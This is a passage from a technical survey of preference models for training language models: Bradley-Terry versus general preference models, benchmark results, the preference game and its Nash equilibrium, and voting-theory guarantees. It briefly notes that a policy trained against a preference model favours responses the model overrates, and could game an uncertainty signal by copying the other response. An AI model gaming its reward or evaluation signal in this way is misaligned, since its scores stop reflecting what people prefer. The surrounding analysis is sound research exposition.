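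With Llama, the 16 combinations scored between 90.2% and 91.9%, and three did worse than Bradley-Terry. The best embedding model's 1.3-point lead is therefore smaller than the 1.7-point spread between versions of the same method.

On RewardBench 2, most of the advantage disappears. The two-number embedding model is slightly behind Bradley-Terry with Gemma and level with it with Llama. The hybrid does best with both base models, but with Llama it leads by less than one point. It gains on factual questions (from 64.6% to 68.4%) and loses on mathematics (from 64.5% to 60.1%). Huang and colleagues stress its results on questions with several equally good answers, but with Llama it beats Bradley-Terry on those by one question out of 102. This benchmark doesn't test for cycles either, because a model that gives each response a single score can rank the correct response above three incorrect ones.

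The size of the base model makes a bigger difference than the choice of preference model. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports 86.3% on RewardBench for a Bradley-Terry model built on Qwen3-8B and 89.9% for one built on Qwen3-14B. Data quality can also matter more, as with Skywork-Reward-V2.

Results for pair models depend on how the benchmark treats the order of the responses. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a strict rule for RewardBench 2, in which a judge must prefer the correct response to every incorrect one, with each pair compared in both orders. *J1* (2025) applies a similar standard to judges that reason before giving a verdict, using JudgeBench and a set of questions with verifiable answers. Its best pair judge gave inconsistent verdicts between the two orders in up to 20% of cases. A version that scored each response separately couldn't be affected by order, but it gave the two responses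 equal scores in as few as 9% of cases. This version was more accurate when an answer had to be right in both orders to count.

### The data that extra freedom requires

A model that must learn each pair separately needs more data than one that can combine information across pairs. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) illustrate this with K responses to one prompt and n votes on each pair. They assume that each response has a true score and, to keep the algebra simple, that the probability of one response being preferred to another is ½ plus the difference between their scores.

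One way to estimate the probability for a pair is to use only the votes on that pair. The other is to estimate each response's score from its results against all the others, then use the difference between the two scores. With K responses and probabilities near 0.5, the second method reduces the variance by a factor of K/2. For ten responses and 100 votes per pair, the standard error is 0.05 with the first method and 0.022 with the second, and the first would need five times as many votes to match the second.

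Formenti and colleagues derive upper bounds on the largest error over all pairs. With 100 votes per pair and 95% confidence, the bounds for ten responses are 0.19 with separate estimates and 0.10 with scores. For 100 responses, they are 0.25 and 0.04. The ratio between the two bounds grows roughly with the square root of the number of responses. Actual errors may be smaller, and their ratio may be different.

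The example assumes that scores are correct, which favours them by leaving out the error that more votes can't remove. Embedding models also don't learn each pair separately, since every comparison involving a response helps to place its vector. They should therefore need less data than the unrestricted method, and the number of planes controls how flexible they are.

When a real dataset has only two responses per prompt, it contains no comparisons among three responses to the same prompt. A general preference model can still predict a loop among three new responses, but only by generalising from other prompts, and nothing in its training data directly confirms or contradicts the prediction. A Bradley-Terry model can't make the mistake of predicting a loop that doesn't exist.

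### Finding the pairs a model gets wrong

Errors on unfamiliar pairs matter because policy training favours responses that the preference model overrates. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) train a policy with an embedding model and warn that their method can amplify any biases in that model.

Formenti and colleagues look for such errors by training five models and checking where they disagree. The five are embedding models based on Qwen2.5-1.5B that represent each response with 16 numbers. Each learned from about 10,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, with no prompts shared between models. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, provided the labels and also served as the standard for correctness.

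On 37,614 new pairs, the average of the five predictions matched DeepSeek's choice 75.7% of the time. When Formenti and colleagues sorted the pairs by the variance between the five predictions, the average matched DeepSeek's choice for 92.0% of the tenth with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the tenth with the highest.

An average prediction close to 50% was a simpler and better sign of error than disagreement. The error rate was 47.5% in the tenth of pairs where the average was closest to 50%, compared with 40.6% in the tenth with the most disagreement. Some of these errors may not be real, because when DeepSeek is almost equally likely to choose either response, even a perfect probability will often favor the one it didn't choose.

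A policy trained to find uncertain pairs can also exploit the simpler signal by copying the other response, which makes every model predict exactly 50%. Copying gets no reward when the signal is disagreement, because five identical predictions have zero variance.

Formenti and colleagues therefore used disagreement as the payoff in a game between two policies. The first policy writes a response and tries to keep disagreement low. The second sees that response and writes an alternative to make disagreement as high as possible. Training raised the share of response pairs above a fixed level of disagreement from 10% to 33.7%.

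To check for actual errors, they asked DeepSeek 11 times about each of 1,600 pairs from the trained policies, and did the same for the starting policies. Of the pairs from the trained policies, 9.6% had both high disagreement and a wrong average prediction, compared with 4.4% of those from the starting policies.

That is an improvement per generated pair, but human labels usually cost far more than generated text, and the starting policies yielded more errors per label. Among the trained policies' high-disagreement pairs, 29.7% were errors. About 10% of the starting policies' pairs had high disagreement, and 4.4% of all their pairs were high-disagreement errors, which implies that around 44% of their high-disagreement pairs were errors. Even without filtering, 34.3% of the starting policies' pairs were errors. With a fixed labelling budget, a developer would have found more errors by generating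 extra pairs with the starting policies and labelling those with high disagreement.

Disagreement also can't reveal errors that all five models share, which are a real risk here because the models have the same base model and the same source of labels. Formenti and colleagues leave open whether correcting the errors they found and retraining would make the preference models more reliable.

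## The preference game and its Nash equilibrium

A policy trained on a reward model has a clear target, the response with the highest score. With a general preference model there may be no such target, because every response in a Condorcet cycle loses to another one. Developers could train the policy to win as often as possible against a fixed opponent, as IPO does, but the resulting policy can depend on which opponent they choose. Munos and colleagues instead let the opponent vary and look for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent.

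### A contest between two policies

To compare two policies, give both the same prompt, draw one response from each, and ask which is better. The chance that π wins is

P(π ≻ π' | x) = Σ π(y | x) · π'(y' | x) · P(y ≻ y' | x), summed over all y and y'

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability 0.7. A policy that produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time wins 56% of its comparisons with a policy that produces each half the time, counting identical responses as half a win for each. Averaging this win rate over prompts gives P(π ≻ π'), the overall preference for policy π over policy π'.

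Munos and colleagues define the target policy as

π* = the policy π that maximises  min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

The formula defines π* as the policy with the highest win rate against whichever rival does best against it. This describes a two-player game in which one player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π'), while the other picks π' and receives P(π' ≻ π). The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use π*, because neither can do better by switching to another policy while the other keeps using π*. If a policy can choose its responses to each prompt independently, the game splits into a separate game for each prompt.

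The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival. The proof has three steps:

1. Any policy wins exactly half its comparisons with a copy of itself. No policy can therefore guarantee itself more than half.
2. If the rival had to reveal its policy first, the other player could copy it and get half. No rival can therefore hold a player who knows its policy below half.
3. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that, in a game like this one, it makes no difference which player has to reveal its policy first, as long as players may randomise. The best result that a player can guarantee is therefore exactly half, and π* achieves it.

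The theorem requires a finite number of responses, which a limit on response length ensures. It also requires that players can choose at random, which a language model already does when it samples responses. When there is no Condorcet winner, a policy that always gave the same response would lose to one that always gave a response the majority prefers to it. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 paper on a version of the game where one player moves first, notes that the equilibrium must mix several responses in this case.

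The guarantee also gives a measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the duality gap, which is the highest win rate any rival can achieve against the policy minus the policy's win rate against that rival. The gap is zero only at equilibrium. If the strongest rival wins 55% of the time, the policy wins 45%, and the gap is 0.10.

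### When one response beats all the others

In the earlier example, A beats B and C with probability 0.55 each, and B beats C with probability 0.95. The table shows how often each response wins against three opponents.

| Opponent | A wins | B wins | C wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Produces A, B and C equally often | 53.3% | 63.3% | 33.3% |
| Always produces B | 55% | 50% | 5% |
| Always produces A | 50% | 45% | 45% |

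B is the best choice against the uniform opponent, and a Bradley-Terry model fit to evenly sampled pairs also ranks B first. But if the opponent improves and always produces B, the best choice becomes A. If the opponent then switches to A too, A is still the best choice, so neither player has a reason to change. Always producing A is the only equilibrium, because any policy that sometimes produces B or C wins less than half its comparisons with A.

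Cai and colleagues make the same criticism of IPO, since a policy that does best against a fixed opponent may still lose to a stronger one. The equilibrium also has a drawback, because it gives up some wins against weak opponents. A beats C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If users mostly compare the policy's answers with poor ones, B is the better choice.

The equilibrium in this example depends only on whether each probability is above or below 0.5. It would still be A if B beat C with probability 0.6 instead of 0.95, or if A's majorities shrank to 0.501. The exact probabilities matter more when the majorities form a cycle.

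### When the majorities form a cycle

Munos and colleagues describe a population with three groups and three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. Each group has a firm preference within one pair of responses and chooses at random within each of the other two pairs. The share of people in each group depends on a number ε.

| Group | Share of the population | Share when ε = 0.06 | Firm preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
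| 1 | 1/3 − ε | 27.3% | y₂ over y₁ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 36.3% | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | 36.3% | y₃ over y₂ |

When people compare y₂ with y₁, all of group 1 and half of everyone else pick y₂. The three probabilities for ε = 0.06 are therefore:

- y₂ beats y₁ with probability 0.273 + 0.727/2 = 0.637.
- y₁ beats y₃ with probability 0.363 + 0.637/2 = 0.682.
- y₃ beats y₂ with the same probability, 0.682.

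These majorities form a cycle, so the equilibrium has to mix. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities with which the policy produces the three responses. A policy that wins exactly half the time against each response also wins half the time against any mixture of them, so no rival can beat it. Against y₁, the policy's win rate is 0.137 above half when it produces y₂ and 0.182 below half when it produces y₃. These must balance, and so must the gains and losses against the other two responses:

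- Against y₁: 0.137 p₂ = 0.182 p₃
- Against y₂: 0.182 p₃ = 0.137 p₁
- Against y₃: 0.182 p₁ = 0.182 p₂

So p₁ equals p₂, and p₃ is about three quarters of either. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they are about 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27 at the equilibrium. The same calculation for general ε gives 1/3 + ε/2 for y₁ and y₂ and 1/3 − ε for y₃.

With evenly sampled pairs and no KL penalty, maximising reward leads to a policy that always produces the response with the highest average win rate.

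| ε | Average win rates of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Reward optimum | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.06 | 0.485, 0.515, 0.500 | Always y₂ | 0.303, 0.303, 0.393 |
| 0 | 0.500, 0.500, 0.500 | Any policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0.06 | 0.515, 0.485, 0.500 | Always y₁ | 0.363, 0.363, 0.273 |

When ε goes from negative to positive, the reward optimum switches completely from y₂ to y₁, however small ε is, while the equilibrium barely changes. Munos and colleagues see this stability as an advantage of the equilibrium, and they think its nearly even mixture better matches a population with diverse preferences.

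Three things weaken the comparison. First, a KL penalty also smooths the reward optimum. For ε = 0.06, the fitted scores are only 0.06, −0.06 and 0. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy that produces all three responses equally often, the best policy produces y₁ 72% of the time and y₂ 7% of the time. For ε = −0.06, the two percentages are swapped, so the policy changes a lot between these values of ε, but it changes continuously.

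Second, the equilibrium can jump too. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the probability that A beats B falls from 0.51 to 0.49. B then beats both other responses, and the equilibrium switches from always producing A to always producing B. The Bradley-Terry ranking stays the same, with B first. The equilibrium changes smoothly in the three-group example because of the cycle, but equilibria don't change smoothly in general.

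Third, the mixture doesn't match the sizes of the groups. Group 3 makes up 36.3% of the population, but the equilibrium produces its favourite, y₃, only 27.3% of the time. The equilibrium produces y₂ 36.3% of the time, though Group 1, which favours it, is only 27.3% of the population. Each response's share depends on how strongly the population prefers one of the other two responses to the other. That preference is weakest between y₁ and y₂, so y₃ gets the smallest share.

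Here, the equilibrium policy also doesn't beat the reward optimum, which always produces y₁. It wins exactly half of their comparisons. Its advantage is that it doesn't lose on average to a policy that always produces y₂, which would beat the reward optimum 64% of the time.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The same solution first appeared in the study of voting. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace it to Germain Kreweras in 1965. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, developed it independently. His method uses votes on pairs of options to build a lottery, meaning a probability for each option, that society likes at least as much as every other lottery. A random draw from this lottery, now called a maximal lottery, picks the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that a maximal lottery is the same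 as the policy Munos and colleagues seek when there is a single prompt, a finite set of responses and no KL penalty.

Kreweras's version used only the direction of each majority, so a 51% majority counted as much as a 99% one. In the three-group example, it would give each response a probability of one third for any ε between −1/3 and 1/3. A developer who replaces vote shares with majority labels before solving the game is using this version. If there is a Condorcet winner, both versions select it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies payoffs that are any function of the preference probability and finds that a broad class of them also selects the Condorcet winner.

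A maximal lottery gives one option a probability of 1 when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise usually divides the probability among only a few options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which fewer than four received any probability on average. They also cite a review of 37 empirical voting studies, which concluded that Condorcet cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. However, these studies concern elections and similar choices, which have far fewer options than a language model has possible responses.

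Computer scientists arrived at the idea through dueling bandits, a problem in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. A search engine, for example, can mix results from two rankings and see which ones users click. Earlier methods mostly assumed that some option beats all the others. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped this assumption and looked for a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any single option. They called this mixture the von Neumann winner. They also let the best choice depend on context, such as information about the user, by treating each policy as one option, so that the von Neumann winner becomes a mixture of policies.

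According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Wang, Liu and Jin brought this goal to reinforcement learning from preferences in 2023. Munos and colleagues then added a KL penalty and applied the method to language models, as did Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the link with voting explicit and argues that training should target maximal lotteries.

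### Adding the KL penalty

As in RLHF, the fitted model may be unreliable far from the reference policy, so Munos and colleagues charge both players for moving away from it. The first player's payoff becomes

P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

The last term is the rival's penalty. The first player can't influence it, so it doesn't affect which π is best, but with it the two payoffs still sum to 1.

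Against a fixed rival, the best reply has the same form as IPO's solution. It is the reference policy reweighted by exp(P(y ≻ π')/β), where P(y ≻ π') is the chance that y beats a response drawn from π'. At equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / β ) / Z

Because π* appears on both sides of the formula, finding it requires solving an equation. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not every time.

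Without the penalty, there can be more than one equilibrium. If people split evenly between the only two responses, for instance, every policy is an equilibrium. Brandl and colleagues note that such cases are rare and can't arise with an odd number of voters who each rank all the options. With the penalty, the equilibrium is always unique. Suppose there were two, π₁ and π₂:

1. Since π₁ is an equilibrium policy, its payoff against π₂ is at least half. Since π₂ is one too, its payoff against π₁ is at least half. The two payoffs add up to 1, so both are exactly half.
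2. Against π₂, then, π₁ does exactly as well as π₂ itself, and no policy can do better.
3. Now take the policy halfway between π₁ and π₂. Its win rate against π₂ is the average of theirs, because win rates are linear in the policy. Its KL penalty is less than the average of theirs, because KL divergence is strictly convex.
4. The halfway policy therefore gets more than half against π₂, which contradicts step 2. The two policies must be the same.

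Munos and colleagues prove the result with a more general theorem about games, but their proof also relies on the KL terms.

The strength of the penalty can change which response the equilibrium favours. The table uses the earlier example, in which A beats both other responses, with a reference policy that produces all three equally often.

| β | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34.7% | 37.4% | 27.9% |
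| 0.18 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| 0.05 | 68.6% | 29.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 98.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

With a strong penalty, both players stay close to the reference policy, so the game is almost the same as maximising the win rate against a fixed, uniform opponent, and B comes first. As the penalty weakens, C becomes rare and B gets fewer easy wins against it. A overtakes B when β falls below about 0.18, where C's share drops to one ninth. Training on the game instead of against a fixed opponent therefore makes little difference unless the penalty is weak enough for the policy to move well away from its starting point.

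The penalty also weakens the guarantee. The equilibrium policy still wins at least half its comparisons with any policy that stays as close to the reference policy as it does. A policy that moves further away can beat it more than half the time, but the excess over one half is at most β times the difference between the two policies' KL divergences from the reference. At β = 0.05, a policy that always produces A beats the equilibrium policy 51.6% of the time.

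Horwitz and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies with or without the KL penalty. The payoff is an average win rate, so a policy that is reliably decent can score the same as one that usually does well but sometimes produces something harmful. They replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and prove that a unique equilibrium still exists if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to this extra weight.

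### When the Bradley-Terry model is right

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the response with the highest score is the Condorcet winner. In this case, without a KL penalty, reward maximisation and the preference game both lead to a policy that always produces this response.

With a penalty, the two policies can differ because the reward objective uses scores and the game uses win rates. In an earlier example, people preferred B to A with probability 0.7, and the reward objective multiplied the odds of B over A by about 24 million at β = 0.05. The game multiplies them by exp(0.2/β), or about 55.

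A smaller β in the game would remove this difference if there were only two responses, but with three, generally no β does. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have Bradley-Terry strengths of 9, 2 and 1. In the reward objective, the gap between the top two scores is always 2.2 times the gap between the bottom two. In the game, where win rates replace scores, the ratio is 2.1 against a uniform opponent but 3.9 against one that nearly always produces the top response. The opponent is the policy itself, so the ratio changes as the policy improves.

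Munos and colleagues use the same three responses to show that the two objectives can rank policies differently. In their example, a constraint forces the policy to produce the bottom response twice as often as the top one. Never producing the middle response gives the highest average score, 0.73. Always producing it gives an average of only 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons with the first policy. This can happen because a large lead in score can raise the average a lot but counts as only one win in a comparison. The constraint is artificial, and the margin is tiny. Under an ordinary KL penalty the difference is milder, since a response with a higher score also has a higher win rate against any opponent. Both objectives therefore favour the responses in the same order, relative to the reference policy, and differ only in how strongly.

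The difference arises because the game measures preferences as probabilities, and it would disappear if the game used log-odds. Ye and colleagues point out that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds payoff is r(y) − r(y'). Each player's choice then affects only its own score and penalty, so the game separates into two ordinary RLHF problems with the same solution. They describe the game as strictly more general than the reward-based approach, and with log-odds it includes standard RLHF as an exact special case. They still use probabilities in their analysis, mostly for historical reasons, though this also avoids the infinite log-odds that make DPO's KL penalty ineffective.

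## What the equilibrium guarantees to people who disagree

An equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with any rival, but that figure is an average over people, and the same people could prefer the rival's response every time. Supporters of Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy towards the equilibrium, argue that it also respects majorities, can still produce several different responses where opinion is divided, and satisfies people better on average than RLHF does.

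### The response a majority prefers

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates the first claim with five people ranking colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others three votes to two. But red wins 7 head-to-head votes in total, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to evenly sampled pairs ranks red first.

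The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train two copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The copy trained by RLHF almost always answered red, and the copy trained with a self-play method that approaches the equilibrium almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, both copies answered blue.

Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, provided that no pair is tied and the weight of the KL penalty shrinks to zero. This property is called Condorcet consistency.

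*Jackpot!* makes a broader case for the equilibrium as a voting rule. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Maximal lotteries, which the equilibrium matches when there is no KL penalty, are the only rule that meets versions of these conditions adapted to random choice. Adding five paraphrases of an answer can reverse a Bradley-Terry ranking, but it doesn't change the other answers' probabilities under maximal lotteries.

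One of Arrow's conditions is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. The equilibrium meets only a weaker form of this condition, in which removing a response with zero probability, like green, leaves the equilibrium unchanged. If two thirds of people prefer A to B and there are no other responses, the policy always produces A. But if there is also a response C, and two thirds of people prefer C to A and two thirds prefer B to C, the policy produces each response a third of the time. A and B become equally likely even though nobody has changed their mind about them.

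The equilibrium also lacks monotonicity, which the Borda rule has. Monotonicity requires that a response never lose probability because people rank it higher, and Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that maximal lotteries violate it. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.6, so the equilibrium produces each a third of the time. If 10% of people move A above B and change nothing else, A beats B with probability 0.7, but A's share falls to a quarter. Because B now loses to A more often, the policy produces B less, which favors C, since C beats A and loses only to B.

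### Staying inside the Smith set

When there is no Condorcet winner, a weaker guarantee applies. The Smith set is the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D and E, the Smith set is A, B and C. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, an equilibrium policy never produces anything outside the Smith set. Suppose the Smith set is A, B and C, and a policy produces these most of the time but occasionally produces D. A rival policy could produce A, B and C in the same proportions and never produce D. It would win half its comparisons against the first policy's A, B and C and more than half against D, so it would win more than half overall, which is impossible against an equilibrium policy.

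RLHF has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, where A beat B and C with probability 0.55 each and B beat C with probability 0.95, the Smith set contains only A, but the Bradley-Terry ranking puts B first.

The larger the Smith set, the fewer responses the guarantee excludes. Liu and colleagues expect that with many responses and a few labellers, one large cycle will usually include every response, so the guarantee will exclude nothing. A response in the set can also get zero probability. In their example, four responses form a single cycle, and the only equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth zero. Yet two thirds of people prefer the fourth response to one of the other three.

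### When the policy mixes responses

Liu and colleagues also prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium policy produces more than one response exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. In that case, it must mix at least three. A policy that always gave the same response would lose to some rival, and a policy that mixed two would lose to a rival that always gave whichever of the two beats the other.

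*Jackpot!* tested this with three people whose colour rankings formed a loop. The copy of Gemma trained with self-play gave each colour about a third of the time. RLHF settled on green, although the three colours had equal support and another run could have settled on a different one.

Liu and colleagues present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, since Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. With three labellers and n responses, the chance that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n. But this result has the same weakness as their theorem on cycles, because a small panel can miss the whole population's Condorcet winner by chance. The mixture would then reflect sampling error more than diversity of opinion.

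The policy also mixes answers because preferences form cycles, not because people disagree. A population split 51 to 49 between two answers disagrees almost as much as possible, but the majority answer is a Condorcet winner, so the policy gives only that answer.

### Average satisfaction

Majorities don't show how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, therefore ask how well a policy trained on comparisons can satisfy the average person. In their model, each person gives every response a utility between 0 and 1. When comparing responses with utilities u and v, the person picks the first with probability σ(κ(u − v)). κ is the same for everyone and measures how reliably people choose what they like better. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) With κ = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth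 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and one worth 0.6 over one worth 0.4 in 73%.

The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any policy within a given KL divergence of the reference policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces. Gölz and colleagues look for the largest value of this ratio over all populations, given unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people might get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

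Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

For κ = 5 this is 2.5 × 1.0067 / 0.9933, or about 2.53. For large κ it is close to κ/2.

The proof builds a population whose comparisons don't reveal which response is best. With κ = 5, suppose 19.9% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while the remaining 80.1% give A 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority nearly always picks A, while the majority picks against it only 62% of the time because its preference is weak. As a result, A wins exactly half its comparisons, and so does every other response, even though A has an average utility of 0.199 and the others only 0.080. A method can therefore only guess which response is A, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong. The resulting distortion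 is about 2.48, and it approaches 2.53 as the majority's utilities shrink towards zero.

The bound rises with κ because more reliable choosers reveal less about how strongly they feel. Someone who always picks the response they like better makes the same choice whether the difference is small or large.

NLHF achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof replaces the curved function σ with straight lines. For utilities between 0 and 1 and κ = 5,

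σ(5(u − v)) − ½ ≤ 1.25u − 0.493v

The number 1.25 is the slope of the curve at zero, where it is steepest, and 0.493 is its average slope between a utility difference of 0 and one of 1. The rest takes three steps:

1. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with any policy inside the same KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. Averaging the inequality over people and responses gives 0 ≤ 1.25 × (equilibrium policy's average utility) − 0.493 × (best policy's average utility). This works because the right-hand side is linear, so only average utilities matter.
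3. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times that of the equilibrium policy.

The result holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any way of sampling the pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. If the usual KL penalty replaces the fixed limit, the result covers comparisons with any policy that is at least as close to the reference policy as the equilibrium policy is.

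### How much worse RLHF can be

Without a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about κ when κ is large, which is about twice NLHF's. It never exceeds the square of NLHF's bound, and that square is 6.4 for κ = 5.

With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in κ. A version of the construction by Gölz and colleagues has three responses and κ = 5:

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
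| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97.5% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C makes up 99.9% of the responses that people compare, so the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C. Both do badly, but B wins 3.1% of the time, mostly because of the minority, and A wins 3.0%, so the reward model scores B slightly higher. If the reference policy almost never produces C, the KL limit can prevent training from making C common, which leaves a choice between A and B. RLHF then selects B, with an average utility of 0.025, even though A's is 0.195, which is 7.8 times as high. This ratio rises to about 500 with κ = 10, a utility of 0.1 for A in the large group, and a minority of 0.02%. NLHF compares A with B directly and selects A, which wins 71% of those comparisons when κ = 5.

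The construction requires people to compare responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparison data come from the reference policy, which is closer to common practice. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps scores within set limits, and conclude that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

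A better worst case also doesn't mean better results for every population. In the earlier example, 50 people ranked A, B, C, 5 ranked A, C, B, and 45 ranked B, C, A. Suppose each person gives their first choice a utility of 1, their second 0.5 and their third 0. With κ = 5, A still beats both other responses, so NLHF without a KL penalty always produces A, which gives an average utility of 0.55. RLHF trained on evenly sampled pairs always produces B, which gives an average of 0.70.

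The guarantee also depends on the strong assumption that a person who chooses consistently cares a lot, which follows from using the same κ for everyone. This assumption fails for an annotator who always prefers bullet points but would hardly mind a paragraph.

### Which payoffs keep these properties

NLHF uses the preference probability itself as the payoff, but a developer could use some function Ψ of it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* works out which functions preserve the guarantees, again without ties or a KL penalty. In every case, probabilities below one half must give a payoff below Ψ(½). The further conditions are:

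| Guarantee | Further condition on Ψ |
| --- | --- |
| Always produces a Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(p) is at least Ψ(½) for every p above ½ |
| Also mixes responses if there is none | Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) is at least 2Ψ(½) |
| Also stays inside the Smith set | Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) equals 2Ψ(½) |

The last two rows assume that Ψ has no jump at ½. Both the plain probability and the log-odds meet all the conditions, so a game with log-odds as its payoff keeps these guarantees even when the Bradley-Terry model fails.

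The conditions also show which errors in a learned preference model matter. To find the Condorcet winner, the model only has to give that response a probability above 0.5 of being preferred to each of the others. That is easy when the true probability is 0.9, but when it is 0.51, a small error is enough to reverse the majority. Staying inside the Smith set also requires that, for any two responses, the probabilities of each being preferred to the other add up to 1. Models that read both responses in one prompt don't guarantee this.

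No smooth payoff, however, guarantees that the policy will reproduce the spread of opinion. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and the target policy produces each response y in proportion to e^(r(y)). With two responses and a 51% preference for one, it would produce them 51% and 49% of the time. *Fundamental Limits* proves that if the payoff is a smooth function of the preference probability for two different responses and a constant for two identical ones, it cannot make the target policy the only equilibrium in every case.

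The obstacle is that the payoff can't depend on the number of possible responses, n, which is unknown and enormous for a language model. If the payoff could depend on n, a developer could make the target policy an equilibrium by setting the payoff to n − 1 when both players give the same response, and otherwise to minus the odds that the rival's response beats the player's own. The target policy's average payoff would then be exactly zero against every response.

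The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds game with this penalty has the same solution as ordinary RLHF. With β = 1 and a reference policy that produces every response equally often, that solution is exactly the target. Real reference policies are far from uniform, so in practice the solution would reflect both people's preferences and how often the reference policy already produces each response.

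### What happens to a minority of 49%

Kim and colleagues point out that when two groups disagree about two responses, both RLHF and NLHF always choose the one the larger group prefers, however small its lead. Condorcet consistency requires this outcome, which gives the minority no guarantee.

In practice, the KL penalty makes the result less extreme. The table shows how often the best policy produces A if the reference policy produces A and B equally often.

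| Share preferring A | NLHF, β = 0.05 | RLHF, β = 0.05 | NLHF, β = 0.01 | RLHF, β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 55% | 69% | 73% | 98% |
| 55% | 73% | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

NLHF looks gentler than RLHF at the same β mainly because their payoffs have different scales. When preference probabilities are near one half, the log-odds used by RLHF change four times as fast as the probabilities used by NLHF, so RLHF with β = 0.2 gives nearly the same figures as NLHF with β = 0.05.

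Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real RLHF policies collapse only partly, because developers stop training before it converges. *Jackpot!* objects that a penalty is a poor way to protect variety, because it pulls the policy towards a pretrained model that isn't aligned with anyone's preferences. If that model rarely writes the minority's preferred answer, the penalty won't restore it.

### Policies that follow population shares

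Kim and colleagues propose requiring proportionality explicitly. If a share w of people rank a response first, the policy must produce it with probability at least αw, where α is positive and can depend on the population. Full proportionality means α = 1. A second requirement limits how much probability people who share a favourite can gain for it by misreporting their rankings. Neither the Borda rule nor maximal lotteries satisfy even weak forms of these requirements.

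Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and produces that person's favourite response, satisfies both in full. But pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to run it. Suppose half of people rank three summaries A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and A and C are each the favourite of half the people. If half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but the favourites are now B and C.

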